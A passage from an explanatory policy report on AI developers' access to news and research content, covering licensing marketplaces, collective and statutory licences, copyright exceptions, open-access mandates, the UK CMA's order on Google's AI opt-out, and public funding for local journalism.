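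AI developers argue that nobody owns facts and that a system can't cover the web if it needs permission from every site. The Delhi High Court accepted a similar argument about training in a case against OpenAI. According to Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the court held that developing language models would become economically unviable if training required licenses from many sources. Publishers reply that a collective license would replace those negotiations with one. Developers can answer that a collective representing a country's whole press faces no competition on price.

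Libraries and open-knowledge groups fear that paid access will entrench the richest companies. A university laboratory can't afford to license thousands of publications, as Google can. Libraries that already pay for journals may have to pay again before software can read them. The Library Copyright Alliance, which represents major American library associations, argued in 2023 that training is generally fair use and that Congress didn't need to change the law.

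Publishers object that free access also helps the richest companies most, because they have the most computing power. Open-knowledge groups can respond by seeking exemptions for public-interest users instead of free access for all. Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the most common open licenses, took roughly this position in December 2025, when it cautiously supported charging crawlers but wanted researchers, educators and cultural institutions to keep their access.

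Small publishers say that AI companies mostly make deals with publishers big enough to sue them. Brookings finds that local newspapers, regional broadcasters, indigenous media and many non-English outlets are effectively absent from the licensing market. Together these outlets hold most of the evidence about places like Alder Street, but negotiating with any one of them may cost a developer more than its articles are worth to the developer. Standard terms or a collective license would lower that cost.

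Small publishers may have lost less traffic from missing these deals than they think. Brookings reports that publishers with deals once had a large advantage in clicks from AI systems, but that this advantage had essentially disappeared by the end of 2025 as clickthrough rates fell sixfold. Small outlets can still argue that they miss out on the fees the deals pay, which matter more when clicks are scarce.

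### Marketplaces and collective licenses

TollBit, a marketplace that charges crawlers for each visit, says more than 7,000 publisher sites have installed its technology. Cloudflare also began by charging per crawl, but in July 2026 it switched to paying publishers when their content contributes to an answer. Pachal reports that Cloudflare's program is still in beta and that Google and Microsoft are testing similar models.

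Paying per use gives developers no reason to avoid collecting sources they may never need, but deciding what counts as use is difficult. In research that Pachal cites, only about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieved appeared in its final answers. Sources that an answer doesn't credit can still influence it. If a marketplace counted only citations, the Wikipedia article that shaped the Alder Street answer would earn nothing. ProRata, which supplies AI search boxes to publishers' websites, instead estimates how much of each answer came from each publisher and promises to divide half the revenue accordingly.

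Low prices are a bigger problem for local reporting. At Exa's rate, an AI system could read the local newspaper's investigation 10,000 times for $10. Even if the newspaper received the full $10, that wouldn't pay for an hour of the reporter's time. A marketplace could therefore restore access to existing articles without paying for new reporting.

A site can state its terms in a form that crawlers can process. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard launched in September 2025, lets a publisher set detailed terms instead of only allowing or refusing a crawler. Like robots.txt, these terms are only a request. SPUR, a related coalition whose founders include the BBC and *The Guardian*, is developing shared technical standards but leaves members to make their own deals.

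RSL's organizers also run a collective that offers AI companies all its members' content for a single price. The Reuters Institute reported in 2026 that the collective had about 1,500 members, including the Associated Press and *The Guardian*, but that its license wasn't yet active.

Denmark has gone further, with a press collective that represents almost the entire news industry, including the public broadcaster, so small outlets negotiate together with large ones. The collective has interim agreements with search engines, including Google and Bing, for snippets in search results. Neither it nor any Danish publisher has an agreement with OpenAI, and in February 2026 the collective announced a lawsuit against the company. Representing so many outlets strengthens the collective but also creates a risk for AI answers. If one newspaper withdraws, an AI system may find the same facts in another,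 but if a whole country's press withdraws, it may have no good substitute.

Governments can also push technology companies to bargain. Brookings cites laws in Australia and Canada as evidence that this is politically possible. But companies may remove content instead of bargaining, as Meta did in 2023 when it responded to Canada's law by removing news from Facebook and Instagram there.

### Statutory licensing

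A statutory license gives developers permission by law and lets a public body set the fee. According to Brookings, a European Parliament study recommended this approach because voluntary deals leave gaps and produce biased collections. The Brookings commentary favors a version that lets publishers opt out and make their own deals. However, the publishers with the most valuable archives would have the strongest reason to opt out, which would bring back some of the gaps.

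India has the most developed plan. *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* (Shukla, 2025) reports that a government committee proposed letting developers train on all lawfully accessed works in return for royalties. Developers would pay only after commercializing their systems, according to *Govt recommends blanket licence for AI cos to use copyright protected works* (Informist, 2025). A new collective would distribute the royalties.

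*One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* objects that copyright owners couldn't opt out of the mandatory license and that the plan favors an intermediary over authors. Supporters can reply that the license would cover small publishers that nobody would otherwise approach for a deal.

More basically, the plan covers AI training rather than AI answers. It also requires lawful access, so it wouldn't get an AI system past a paywall. It would therefore make none of the missing Alder Street documents available for an answer. The plan also isn't law. The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026 but still hadn't prepared it in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

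### Copyright exceptions and open access

Wider exceptions have lost political support in several countries. The UK government backed away from one in March 2026, and a House of Lords committee has urged it to rule out any exception for training. India's committee also rejected one. Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India* notes that Nasscom, a technology industry body, dissented and asked for an exception with an opt-out.

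An exception would help most with free pages that developers can fetch but aren't sure they may copy. It permits copying but doesn't guarantee access, so publishers can respond with paywalls or stronger blocks. Developers could then have access to fewer texts, and human readers would lose free access too.

Open-access mandates widen access more directly. Since July 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has required researchers it funds to make their accepted manuscripts free to read as soon as the journal publishes the article. The UK's main public research funder has gone further since 2022 by requiring an open license for most articles. Only the open license clearly lets developers copy the articles into a corpus.

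If a funder with an open-license rule had paid for the Alder Street study, a system could have reported the recovery in spending, and any reader could have checked it. Few other remedies make answers both more accurate and easier to check. But new mandates usually don't open older papers, and research without a grant may stay closed. Where journals charge authors to publish openly, well-funded researchers have an advantage.

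### Separate controls for search and AI answers

On 3 June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI features without losing their place in ordinary search. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) covers the use of content in training and in answers. Google must also attribute content clearly and report how often users click on it. Most of these duties took effect on 3 December 2026, but Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages.

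The order applies to answers shown to UK users, wherever the publisher is based, but Google has made its main control available worldwide. Google says this control doesn't affect training, so a publisher that wants to keep its material out of both AI answers and training must also use Google-Extended.

At first, this remedy can only remove sources. The CMA expects it to strengthen publishers' position in negotiating content deals with Google, and those deals could later bring their work back on paid terms. That depends on whether publishers can afford to withdraw their work.

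Many doubt that Google's AI opt-out will help publishers. In Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*, Stuart Forrest, formerly of the publisher Bauer, objects that Google includes publishers by default and didn't give them the click data they need to judge what they would lose by opting out. He also fears that Google will present low use of the opt-out as proof that publishers are satisfied. The CMA's Will Hayter replied that the order allows either an opt-in or an opt-out system, so the default is Google's choice.

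Publishers also dislike having one switch for several features. Chris Dicker, whose company owns Trusted Reviews, said in the autumn that "everyone is holding off" until the click data arrived (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*). Google had to give UK publishers that data by 3 December but hadn't said whether others would get it. The European Commission has asked publishers whether they intend to use the switch (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*).

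Many publishers wanted the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. They argued that separate crawlers would show them how Google used their content, and they pointed out that Google already runs several. Google called the idea an extreme remedy. The CMA judged separate crawlers and better controls about equally effective, but it chose the controls because they would be cheaper. Separate crawlers would impose a small cost on each site, which would add up across the web. The CMA also noted that Google's other crawlers operate on a much smaller scale than its main one.

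With this choice, only a site's owner can see its current setting, a drawback for outsiders that the CMA's comparison doesn't emphasize. If Google had separate crawlers, anyone could check the site's robots.txt for a refusal. The CMA's reporting rules may partly make up for this. Google must report every six months in the first year, including data on how many publishers use each control, and the CMA expects to require a public version.

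Page-level control could make the gaps smaller but more damaging. The Alder Street newspaper might leave its routine stories in AI answers and withhold only its investigation, the one article without a good substitute. A count of outlets would not reflect this loss, because the newspaper would still be included.

The CMA's companion order, *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), covers the sources that stay and requires Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features.

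### Public funding and labels

Licensing can pay only for work that somebody wants to buy, and local reporting may never attract enough buyers. *AI's got news for you*, from the think tank IPPR, warns that AI is eroding the financial incentives to produce news, with no clear replacement. IPPR has proposed public support for local and investigative journalism.

Public money already pays for some local reporting. The BBC, funded mostly by a compulsory license fee, pays for more than 150 local reporters in Britain who cover councils and share their stories with partner outlets. A reporter like that could have attended the meeting where Alder Street's traders complained. But AI systems may still be unable to use these stories, because the outlets that publish them can block crawlers. A funder could require an open license, although commercial partners might then be less willing to take part.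 Critics worry that publicly funded reporters will go easy on the government, so the funder needs to be independent of the officials those reporters cover.

IPPR has also proposed standard labels showing what kinds of sources an AI news answer draws on, which developers could adopt voluntarily. A label on the first Alder Street answer might read "one council report, one campaign group, no news reporting", so the reader would know that the answer had a narrow basis. The label would be more useful if it also showed that the system could not open two studies.
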